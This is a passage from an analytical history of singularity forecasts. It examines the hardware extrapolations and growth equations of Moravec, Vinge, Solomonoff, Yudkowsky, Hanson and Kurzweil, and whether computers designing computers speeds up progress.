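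Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution could as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size. He accepted that his estimate could be too high or too low, because the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain.

Even a brain estimate that is a hundred times too low makes the forecast less than seven years early if the price-performance of computers doubles every year, and ten years early if it doubles every 18 months.

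### The curve bends upward

Moravec's chart shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy on about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. By his reading, this figure rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so it doubled every four years and then every two. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be 12 months by the late 1990s. Moravec called this "faster than exponential growth" in the caption he wrote for his book *Robot* (*Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*; Moravec, 1998). In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), which contains extracts from the same chapter, he wrote that the doubling time had halved in three decades.

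This claim is stronger than any he had made from the transistor prices of 1976. Sandberg tried fitting the numbers to a hyperbola, the curve of a finite-time singularity, and reported that they seemed to be "just superexponential". The data showed acceleration but didn't particularly support a hyperbola.

The early part of the curve is weakly supported. AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as small and ambiguous. In one series a tenfold gain takes 20 years, compared with about 13 in Moravec's figures, and an early version of Nordhaus's data shows computing getting worse.

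The recent data have a different problem. Students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the figures for 1987 to 1994, so the people choosing the machines changed at about the time the curve steepened. The machines of the 1990s also lie closer together on the chart. Moravec attributed this to competition driving poor machines off the market faster, but it could equally be because the students looked up well-known models. If the earlier years include more poor-value machines than the later ones, the average will rise faster than the technology improved.

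Still, the students probably did not create the whole bend. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, using a separate collection of prices, also found that growth in MIPS per dollar sped up, eventually reaching tenfold every 3.5 years. That is close to Moravec's 12-month doubling. But their acceleration follows a slow period covering the 1970s and 1980s, while Moravec's starts in the 1980s. The difference matters because Moravec takes his evidence about design from that decade. Kurzweil's later chart can't settle the timing, since the source list in *Exponential Growth of Computing* includes Moravec's data.

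### What the drafting boards prove

Moravec's 1998 paper contains two sentences of evidence on design. He writes that in the 1980s cheap, powerful workstations replaced the drafting boards of circuit and computer designers, and software took over more and more of the design steps. He says manufacturers needed two years to bring a new generation of computers to market at the start of the decade, and later less than nine months. He gives no source for these figures and names no company. The order of his sentences suggests that the software shortened the cycle and that the shorter cycle steepened the curve, but he doesn't say either outright.

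Suppose Moravec is right about the cycle, and that around 1980 a new generation came out every two years and doubled performance, which fits his doubling time for the period. If generations then came nine months apart with the same gain, performance would double every nine months. But Moravec reports doubling times of 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s. At those rates, a nine-month generation is only 41 or 68 percent better than the one before, respectively. Manufacturers were therefore releasing smaller improvements more often, so the shorter cycle doesn't by itself mean faster progress.

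It may not even describe how often new products came out. A firm with several design teams can launch a computer every year while each one takes two years to develop. If that firm cuts development to nine months, its customers get each advance in chips 15 months sooner, but the chips don't improve any faster. If chips double every two years and the firm makes the cut gradually over a decade, the doubling time of its computers would fall from 24 months to about 21 for that decade, then return to 24 once development time stopped falling.

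Intel released its main processors of the period, the 386, 486 and Pentium, four years apart. Moravec's nine months therefore probably refers to companies that built computers around other firms' chips. Design software could help these companies finish a machine sooner, but most of the gain in speed would have come from the chip.

The timing also fits poorly with the case for design feedback. Moravec wrote in 1978 that computers were already helping to design every new integrated circuit. Yet on his chart, the doubling time stayed at two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, while design software went from nonexistent to standard. A defender of design feedback could reply that the early tools were crude and that the workstations of the 1980s were what sped up progress. The early tools may also have only kept the curve from flattening, as design software perhaps did at Intel.

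Moravec gives other reasons in the same paragraph. Microcomputers reached the consumer market in the 1980s, and the industry became more diverse and competitive. Two-year doubling had become a target, and companies that missed it lost business. In his account of the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips had nearly reached their limits, but solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and firms redirected "enormous resources" to get them into production. He lists shorter-wavelength light, better insulators, lower voltages and several other improvements, but not design software. Spending feedback explains at least as much of his story as design feedback does, and the chart can't separate their effects.

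Moravec had claimed that research on artificial intelligence advances at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to dismiss most of the researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers, whose computers double in power every year, reach human-level performance in year 20. With 125 researchers and eight times the computing power each, the hardware is ready in year 17, and with ten researchers it is ready in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, because many advances depend on luck and therefore require many attempts.

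Hanson answered that the model needed a "production function", a rule for how many successful attempts come from a given number of researchers with a given amount of computing power. A model of chip design needs the same kind of rule. If engineers are the scarce input, faster workstations soon stop helping, but if computing is scarce, each generation of computers can speed up the design of the next. Moravec had no such rule in 1998 and did not put the feedback into equations until 1999.

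### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec chose $1,000 as his benchmark price because a machine that can do what a person does makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. Supercomputers in 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but he saw no reason for anyone to tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars "to develop one ersatz-human". By his figures, a personal computer costing a few thousand dollars did somewhat over 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings.

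| Doubling time from 1997 on | Date for 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2027 |
| 24 months | 2037 |

Moravec forecast cheap hardware for the 2020s. His forecast did not depend on the doubling time continuing to shrink, and it could hold even if progress returned to the slower pace of the 1980s. If cheap hardware arrived on schedule, it would support his extrapolation, but it would be weak evidence for continued acceleration and no evidence for design feedback.

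Moravec thought the pace might quicken further. He expected existing methods to last another decade and produce chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. After that, he looked to quantum-interference devices, which switch using the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they shrink. He thought they could be over a thousand times denser than 1998 circuits, and possibly a thousand times as fast.

Moravec gave separate dates for hardware and intelligence. He forecast that 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, which can be checked against price data. In *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec), he expected robots with computers of this power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

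## Vernor Vinge and the equations for computers that speed up their own design, 1983 to 2013

Moravec named his equations of 1999 after Vinge, although Vinge made his own argument entirely in words. Vinge (2005) began a list of his writings on the subject with an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. He gave the full argument in 1993, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In his paper for it, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

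### A steady curve and a window of 25 years

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to their computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which Vinge said had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Based mostly on that curve, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for 30 years.

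Vinge believed that technology in general was accelerating, but his forecast doesn't require computing to speed up before superhuman intelligence arrives. He took the idea of runaway improvement after that point from Good, and complained only that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be anyone's tool.

Vinge supported the idea of a runaway with an analogy about speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can test them. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. He thought machines that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. The analogy makes a big jump in the pace of progress more believable, but it doesn't fill the gap in Good's argument, because it doesn't account for how much harder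 each further improvement would be.

Vinge's window matches an estimate he cited from Moravec. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, or between 2002 and 2032. But Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. That should have pushed the late end of his window past 2032. This may not have worried him because he thought amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building an artificial one. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

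A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak. Doubling every 18 months would close that gap in 50 years, by 2042. Vinge instead concluded that the singularity might never happen, because hardware would stop improving first.

### Vinge on automated design

Vinge discusses automated design mainly to explain why hardware might stop improving. He expected that if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. On this view, design software maintains the rate of improvement, as it seems to have done at Intel, but doesn't increase it. Clock speeds did stall soon after 2000, but because of heat, not a failure to automate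 design.

Vinge mentions computer-aided design only once, among the symptoms to expect as the singularity approaches. He wrote that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and that symbolic mathematics programs and "cad/cam" (CAD plus software that controls manufacturing) already spared people most low-level drudgery. The remark is about jobs, and he does not offer it as evidence that hardware was improving faster. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), reads more into the paper, crediting Vinge with the argument that automated design influences progress in computing and creates strong incentives to automate further. Vinge thought competition made every advance in automation compelling, but he gave no measurements of its effect on design.

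In an April 2005 talk to the USENIX computing conference, Vinge warned against relying on any extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and built three scenarios on different futures for Moore's law. Growth could end in a catastrophe, for example if an electromagnetic pulse destroyed the semiconductors on which everything had come to depend. It could also level off, or continue long enough to produce the singularity.

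The levelling-off scenario rests on what Vinge called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law, which holds that the most software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Every tenfold gain in hardware power then yields the same fixed improvement in software. At the Accelerating Change conference that September, Vinge (2005) listed the signs of levelling off: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to support radical hardware research. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe. It might take years (a soft takeoff) or perhaps less than 100 hours (a hard takeoff).

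### Doubling times that halve

Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career on the theory of machine learning, quantified runaway progress in computing eight years before Vinge's NASA paper. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) starts from the idea that the pace of this progress depends on the number of computer scientists. Once machines can do computer scientists' work, money can buy more machines to do it.

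Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the money buys, and the second that price-performance improves in proportion to the size of the community. Solomonoff took the normal doubling time to be four years, which makes A equal to 0.693/4, or 0.173. When there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives

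dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the square, c becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite in 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. (Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the budget by 99 percent delays the date by only about 17 years, because human scientists keep making the hardware cheaper.

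To date the infinity, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Hardware with the power of ten thousand brains would then cost $100 billion, falling to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from that point makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity in 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, because he wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. In his own equations, he least trusted the assumption that costs would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He did expect capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years after 2025.

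Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated his version in three lines. He argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Computer power would therefore become infinite four years after computers reach human equivalence. Hanson (1996) quoted these lines on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

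With the more usual doubling time of 18 months, the arithmetic is as follows. The first doubling takes 18 months and leaves the designers thinking twice as fast, so the next takes nine, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

If the designers speed up continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, infinity comes after only 26 months.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and that only thinking takes time. The table shows what happens without these assumptions. In the third column, three months of each 18 go to tasks that faster thinking can't shorten, such as building and testing chips. In the last column, every doubling needs twice as much thinking as the one before.

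| Doubling | Months, thinking only | Months, three of them fixed | Months, twice the thinking each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.8 | 18 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 4.9 | 18 |
| In the long run | Infinite after 36 months | One doubling every three months | One doubling every 18 months |

With three months of unavoidable delay per generation, computer speed no longer becomes infinite. It grows exponentially, six times as fast as before, which would still be extraordinary. If the difficulty doubles with each generation, superhumanly fast designers only keep Moore's law going at its old pace.

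Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

### Hanson's and Sullivan's objections

In 1998, Hanson sought a better argument from the singularity's supporters. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge's response started from two claims, neither of them about doubling times. He said that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that the progress that followed would be qualitatively harder to understand.

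Hanson argued in his comment that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder. This is the most direct objection to the claim that design feedback causes acceleration, and it does not depend on assumptions about future machines.

The discussion then spread to the Extropians list, where Hanson discussed a longer version of Yudkowsky's interval argument. *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998) called it the closest he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth, and asked what the pace of progress was supposed to depend on. If it depends on all human thinking, computing should have improved as the population grew, yet for most of history it didn't improve at all. If it depends only on thinking in hardware research, doubling times should have shortened in proportion to the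 number of researchers. Hanson believed they had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also wouldn't expect progress to go twice as fast if the industry doubled its research staff the following year.

This weakens Solomonoff's argument most, because his second equation makes the pace of progress proportional to the size of the community. Yudkowsky's argument is easier to defend, because a researcher who thinks twice as fast finishes a chain of dependent steps in half the time, while adding a second researcher may not shorten it at all. But if the industry needed more and more people to keep the doubling time constant, each doubling was probably taking more work, and fast thinkers would have to do that work too.

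Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disputed Yudkowsky's description of Moore's law as the achievement of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan (1998) answered that programs for laying out and simulating chips are a big enhancement, and that engineers use each chip to help design the next. He doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors, at least not in two years. In his view, computers were already helping to design computers and the result was exponential growth, so he expected the next step to be exponential as well and saw no reason why it should be explosive.

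Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that it wasn't plausible as it stood because nothing justified an endless series of doublings. He still considered it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson (1998) answered that the scenario might be greatly optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against those criticisms before anyone accepted it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because leaving out factors that would speed progress gives a lower bound only if all the factors that would slow it are included, and the scenario omitted fixed delays and rising difficulty.

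### Moravec's equations of 1999

Five months later Moravec wrote down the kind of rule Hanson had been asking for. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses two quantities. W is world knowledge, and V is the speed and memory of computers. He assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

V = exp(W).

If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. Growth is exponential even though computers play no part in their own design, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not evidence of design feedback.

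Next, Moravec supposes that computers do all the work and produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, so that dW/dt = V. The solution is

V = −1/t,

where t is negative and counts up to zero. Computing power becomes infinite at t = 0. This is Yudkowsky's argument in continuous form.

Moravec regarded a third case as the most realistic. People go on working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

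dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

This also becomes infinite at t = 0, but for a long time it looks like ordinary exponential growth. Suppose the doubling time without help from computers is 18 months. Ten years before t = 0, computers contribute 1 percent as much as people do, and the doubling time is 17.8 months. No historical series is accurate enough to distinguish that from 18. The doubling time is 16.2 months with five years to go, 10.9 with two and 6.7 with one. If the equation were true, a forecaster could learn almost nothing about what was coming from decades of steady growth, and there would be little time left once the acceleration showed up in the data.

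Moravec thought V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". It holds when innovations are independent, so their gains multiply. For example, a better sorting method might halve the computation a job needs, a simpler processor design might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space, for a combined factor of eight. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing store of it takes computing power. Moravec therefore tried weaker assumptions, and most of them, including V = exp(√W), still produced a singularity. When he made computing power merely proportional to knowledge, V = W, the result was exponential growth without a singularity.

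Moravec was surprised to find the singularity again when he set total computing power V equal to the square of knowledge, W². He assumed that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. One of the two factors of W comes from the growing number of computers, which somebody has to pay for. Without that added spending, better designs would produce only exponential growth, not a singularity.

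### Why a small change in returns matters so much

The border had to lie somewhere between V = W and V = W², and Moravec returned to it four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses a single quantity x and an exponent slightly above one:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n if x starts at 1.

The solution becomes infinite at t = n, which is t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1 and t = 100 for 1.01. The infinity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. The equation is then dx/dt = x, and growth is exponential.

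With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. Times that keep shrinking by a fixed percentage add up to a finite total, just as 18, 9, 4.5 and so on add up to 36. So infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, even if the percentage is tiny.

Moravec then looked for growth that speeds up without ever becoming infinite, and found it in

dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which gives x = exp(e^t − 1).

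This is double exponential growth. Each doubling of x now adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. In the long run the doubling times shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Squaring the factor (1 + log x) makes the times shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, which have a finite sum, so x again reaches infinity in a finite time.

| Growth rate of x | How doubling times change | Result |
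|---|---|---|
| 1 | They stay the same | Exponential |
| 1 + log x | They shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | Double exponential |
| (1 + log x)² | They shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | Infinite at t = 1 |
| x^0.1 | Each is 7 percent shorter | Infinite at t = 10 |
| x | Each is half as long | Infinite at t = 1 |

Vinge's Murphy's law belongs in the second row. Suppose that V = exp(W) still holds but that computers help designers only in proportion to the logarithm of their speed. The growth rate of V is then 1 + log V, so V grows double exponentially. Computing would level off, as Vinge feared, only if something else also went wrong. Each new piece of knowledge might add less than the last, for example, or customers might stop paying for faster machines.

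Data can't settle which row is correct. With an 18-month doubling time, an ordinary exponential grows 22,000-fold in a little over 21 years. Over the same period, the curve with an exponent of 1.01, which reaches infinity in finite time, ends up only 1.7 times as high. Estimates of the speed of early computers differ by more than that.

Sandberg found the same sensitivity across a range of economic models, where even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. He noted that economists often choose equations that rule out an infinite result, and questioned the practice because an equation can describe the present and near future well but fail later. He judged a model by whether it has a strong connection to reality. Moravec's equations have little, since he chose their forms for simplicity and fitted none of them to measurements. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that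 Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above one was hard to justify but that he could defend a logarithmic factor. Kurzweil's own equations also give a double exponential.

### Using a computer and running on one

Yudkowsky returned to the interval argument ten years after the mailing list exchange, this time distinguishing two kinds of feedback that earlier writers had treated as one. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he responds to the claim that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. As a test, he asks how much the pace would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018.

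Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to about 19 in the first case and fall to about 17 in the second. He did not think computing was what limited the engineers, and assumed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories. He acknowledged that he didn't work at Intel and might be wrong.

Then he imagined the engineers *running* on the chips, as software copies of human minds. After six doublings, the chips would make them think 64 times as fast, and progress would be 64 times as fast too. He wrote this as dy/dt = e^y, where y is the thinking time the engineers have accumulated, and it has the same finite-time singularity as Moravec's second equation. If engineers at that speed needed ten years of thought to get past an obstacle, the rest of the world would wait less than two months.

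He said the scenario requires that the customers and investors run on the chips too, that robots speed up along with the minds, and that the technology not reach a physical limit. Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show what strong feedback looks like.

Computers ten years ahead, at 18 months a doubling, are about 100 times as powerful. On his guess about Intel, that hundredfold gain would cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17, which makes the growth rate proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.012. Even with feedback this weak, Moravec's 2003 equation gives a finite-time singularity, in roughly 175 years. That is so far off that physical limits, rising difficulty or anything else the equation leaves out will matter first.

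A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on the hardware of 1998. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, and that the bill would still be an insignificant part of its income. But if machines of 1998 gave a hundredth of the computing per dollar, and Intel spent even 1 percent of its budget on computing, the same work would have cost as much as the entire budget. The engineers could presumably have managed with less simulation, but the dispute was about how much less. Yudkowsky conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Nobody in the discussion had figures from a chip company.

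Hanson made a more general objection about how people define recursion. If it means accelerating growth, he wrote, it is an open question whether sped-up researchers are an example. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, growth may not accelerate, because some loops don't have that effect. He also called the model "extremely stark" because it omitted the usual elements of even the simplest theories of economic growth. Yudkowsky agreed that most such systems would not take off, and said that one with flat or bounded output could stay stuck for a billion years.

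### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the disagreement as a question about returns, the answer to which he had previously assumed. He asks how much new thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He separates this from a general economic speedup and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. When k is below one, the reaction dies out. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

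If k is below one for intelligence, the result is what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so a machine that invests w units of work might get back only log(w). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908. Adding that return to the original 1,000 units raises the next return to 6.915, where it stays.

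Whether computer chess supports this case depends on how progress is measured. Ratings rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means that the stronger player can expect to win 64 percent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the programs improved exponentially. Chess results don't show which measure matters for designing the next machine.

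With k slightly above one, the result is "combustion". The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Machines would join it gradually and raise its growth rate, each contributing only a small part. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. But *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argued that in about a century and a half the economy could enter a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. A new technology could bring this forward if it raised the return on investment enough. This form of spending feedback doesn't require machines that design better machines.

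Yudkowsky himself defends the explosion, with k well above one. His main evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the step before, so intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Humans have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, as a machine could. But evolution does not design the way an engineer does, so the time it took may be a poor guide to how hard the same improvements would be for a machine.

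The reactor also shows why delays matter. Only 0.6 percent of its neutrons appeared late, but without them k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion to rely on immediate returns, from a machine that rewrites its own software or takes over more computers without first having to build a chip factory. Better chips give delayed feedback, because each generation has to be designed, manufactured and sold before it can help with the next.

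He left the size of the returns as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its curve precisely enough for historical observations to prove it wrong.

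## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who worked on reading machines and speech recognition. In a 2002 talk published by the online magazine Edge, he said he studied trends because an invention has to make sense in the world that exists when the inventor finishes it, three or four years after starting. He set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a book in 1999. In a 2001 essay, he added equations and a fitted curve that history could prove wrong, the kind of curve Yudkowsky asked for twelve years later. He corrected the equations in another book in 2005.

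### What speeds up

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil derives the law of accelerating returns from a broader law about time and chaos. He argues that the time between important events in a process grows longer as disorder increases and shorter as order increases. The law of accelerating returns covers the second case: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up". He uses "order" to mean information that fits a purpose, so a telephone book twice as thick contains more data but no more order.

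Kurzweil bases the law on two premises. The first is that evolution takes its variety from the disorder around it, which never runs out. The second is that evolution builds on the order it has already produced. DNA, for example, recorded successful designs, so later experiments could start from them. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of evolution, with written records in place of genes, and concludes that its order also grows exponentially. But the argument has the same gap as Good's, because the premises don't establish how much each advance contributes to the next.

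Whether the law implies shorter doubling times depends on what counts as an event. Kurzweil wrote that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000, while by 1999 the industry was adding another every day. (His figures for 1998 give about one every four days.) Under any exponential, even one with a constant doubling time, each additional MIPS takes less time than the last. Kurzweil noted that exponential growth is "just another way of expressing an exponentially quickening pace". The 1999 form of the law is therefore compatible with an ordinary exponential.

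Two years later, Kurzweil (2001) made a stronger claim in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which describes two feedbacks. In the first, each stage of technology supplies better methods for creating the next, which makes progress exponential. In the second, people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which adds "a second level of exponential growth" and makes the growth double exponential. For computers, the first is design feedback and the second is spending feedback.

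He kept to this division afterwards. In his 2002 Edge talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, he again attributed the second level of acceleration to the resources that better price-performance attracts, rather than to machines designing machines. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) adds that the number of chips manufactured was growing exponentially, as was the power of each chip.

Kurzweil also applied the law to technology as a whole. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, while the twentieth had brought about 25. A steady doubling every decade would give 14,800 years for the twenty-first century and 14 for the twentieth. His figures are both higher, which fits his remark that the acceleration is itself increasing, but nobody can check a figure for "years of progress" without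 a unit of progress. He did have a unit for computing, and he could apply it to a century of machines.

### Design by computers as a resource that doesn't run out

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. In the 1990s, he wrote, designers used computer workstations, the computers worked out many details of the next generation, and largely automatic factories produced it. He repeated the passage almost word for word in 2004 and in the 2005 book.

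Kurzweil made his most specific claim about design in the 2002 talk. He said that designers set some high-level parameters and software then automatically computes twelve levels of intermediate design, and that designing a computer "now goes much more quickly". He didn't list the twelve levels, name a company or give any design times, whereas Moravec had given two figures, two years and nine months.

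Kurzweil's description of twelve automatic levels is plausible, given what Intel's software could already do in the 1980s. But the number of levels indicates only how much of the work software does, and he needed to show that chips were ready sooner. At Intel, such software had helped the teams keep up as chips grew larger, but they had not released chips more often. To support his claim of acceleration, Kurzweil would have needed design times from several dates, or at least evidence that automation was growing faster than the chips were.

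Kurzweil uses computer-aided design differently, to answer the standard objection that exponential growth ends when resources run short. Rabbits that reach a new habitat, such as Australia, multiply exponentially until they lack food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the disorder of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. The other is the order the process has already created, and his recent example is design tools that allow rapid development of the next computers. He is explaining why growth can continue, which is a weaker claim than that growth speeds up.

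Better tools don't help if there is nothing left to improve, so this argument doesn't fully answer the rabbit objection. Kurzweil accepted that any single technology, which he called a paradigm, runs out of room for improvement. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. He also accepted an ultimate limit on what matter and energy can compute, but his models put it beyond the twenty-first century. Until then, his argument relied on a new paradigm replacing each old one.

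In 2004 Kurzweil described how one paradigm replaces another. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds for a successor, and research money flows towards it. The successor is usually already in use somewhere. By about 1960, engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and still maintain the vacuum, but transistors had already found a market in portable radios. This explanation again relies on investment, but it also requires a suitable successor to be physically possible, which investment can't guarantee.

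### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's evidence for a century of exponential growth is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted to 1998 dollars with the consumer price index. The chart covers 49 machines from 1900 to 1998 and counts one addition as one calculation. A note in the book gives the data. Hollerith's tabulator of 1908 took 50 seconds per addition, or 0.02 calculations per second, and cost the equivalent of $154,000, so $1,000 bought 0.00013 calculations per second. With a Pentium II computer of 1998, $1,000 bought 133 million, a trillion times as many.

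| Technology | Machines | Years | Best value on the chart (calculations per second per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 5 | 1900–1928 | 0.001 |
| Electrical relays | 3 | 1939–1941 | 0.05 |
| Vacuum tubes | 11 | 1943–1955 | 16 |
| Separate transistors | 12 | 1958–1966 | 1,800 |
| Integrated circuits | 18 | 1968–1998 | 133 million |

Moore's law covers only the last row, so Kurzweil calls it the fifth paradigm. The first point on the chart is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the 1830s and never completed. Kurzweil entered it under 1900 because he judged that the necessary mechanical technology was available then.

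Kurzweil reported that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. The data points scatter widely around these rates. The PDP-8, a small computer from 1965, gave 36 times as many calculations per dollar as IBM's 360 Model 75 from the following year. Measured from the Univac I of 1951, the doubling time is 1.4 years if the period ends with the PDP-8 and 2.9 years if it ends with the IBM machine. His two-year figure is a reasonable middle value, but it depends on drawing a curve through all the points.

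Kurzweil's interpretation of the curve changed. In 1999 he fitted a fourth-order polynomial, which can bend several times, and wrote that the result was close to a straight line. It bent only slightly upward, and he doubted that the bend meant very much. Smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit on a chip. He argued that early computers had benefited mostly from faster switching, whereas by the 1990s processors were also using the extra transistors to do several calculations at once. If speed and number each double every two years, a machine that exploits both improves fourfold in that time, so its performance doubles every year.

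This explanation requires neither design feedback nor growing budgets. It also predicts that the acceleration will end once computers make full use of both improvements, after which the doubling time stays at one year. Kurzweil called this the more conservative assumption and based his 1999 forecasts on it.

By 2001 Kurzweil no longer suggested that the bend might be temporary. He wrote that when he plotted the 49 machines he "didn't get a straight line" but another exponential curve.

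### The fitted curve

Kurzweil gave the new curve as a formula, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

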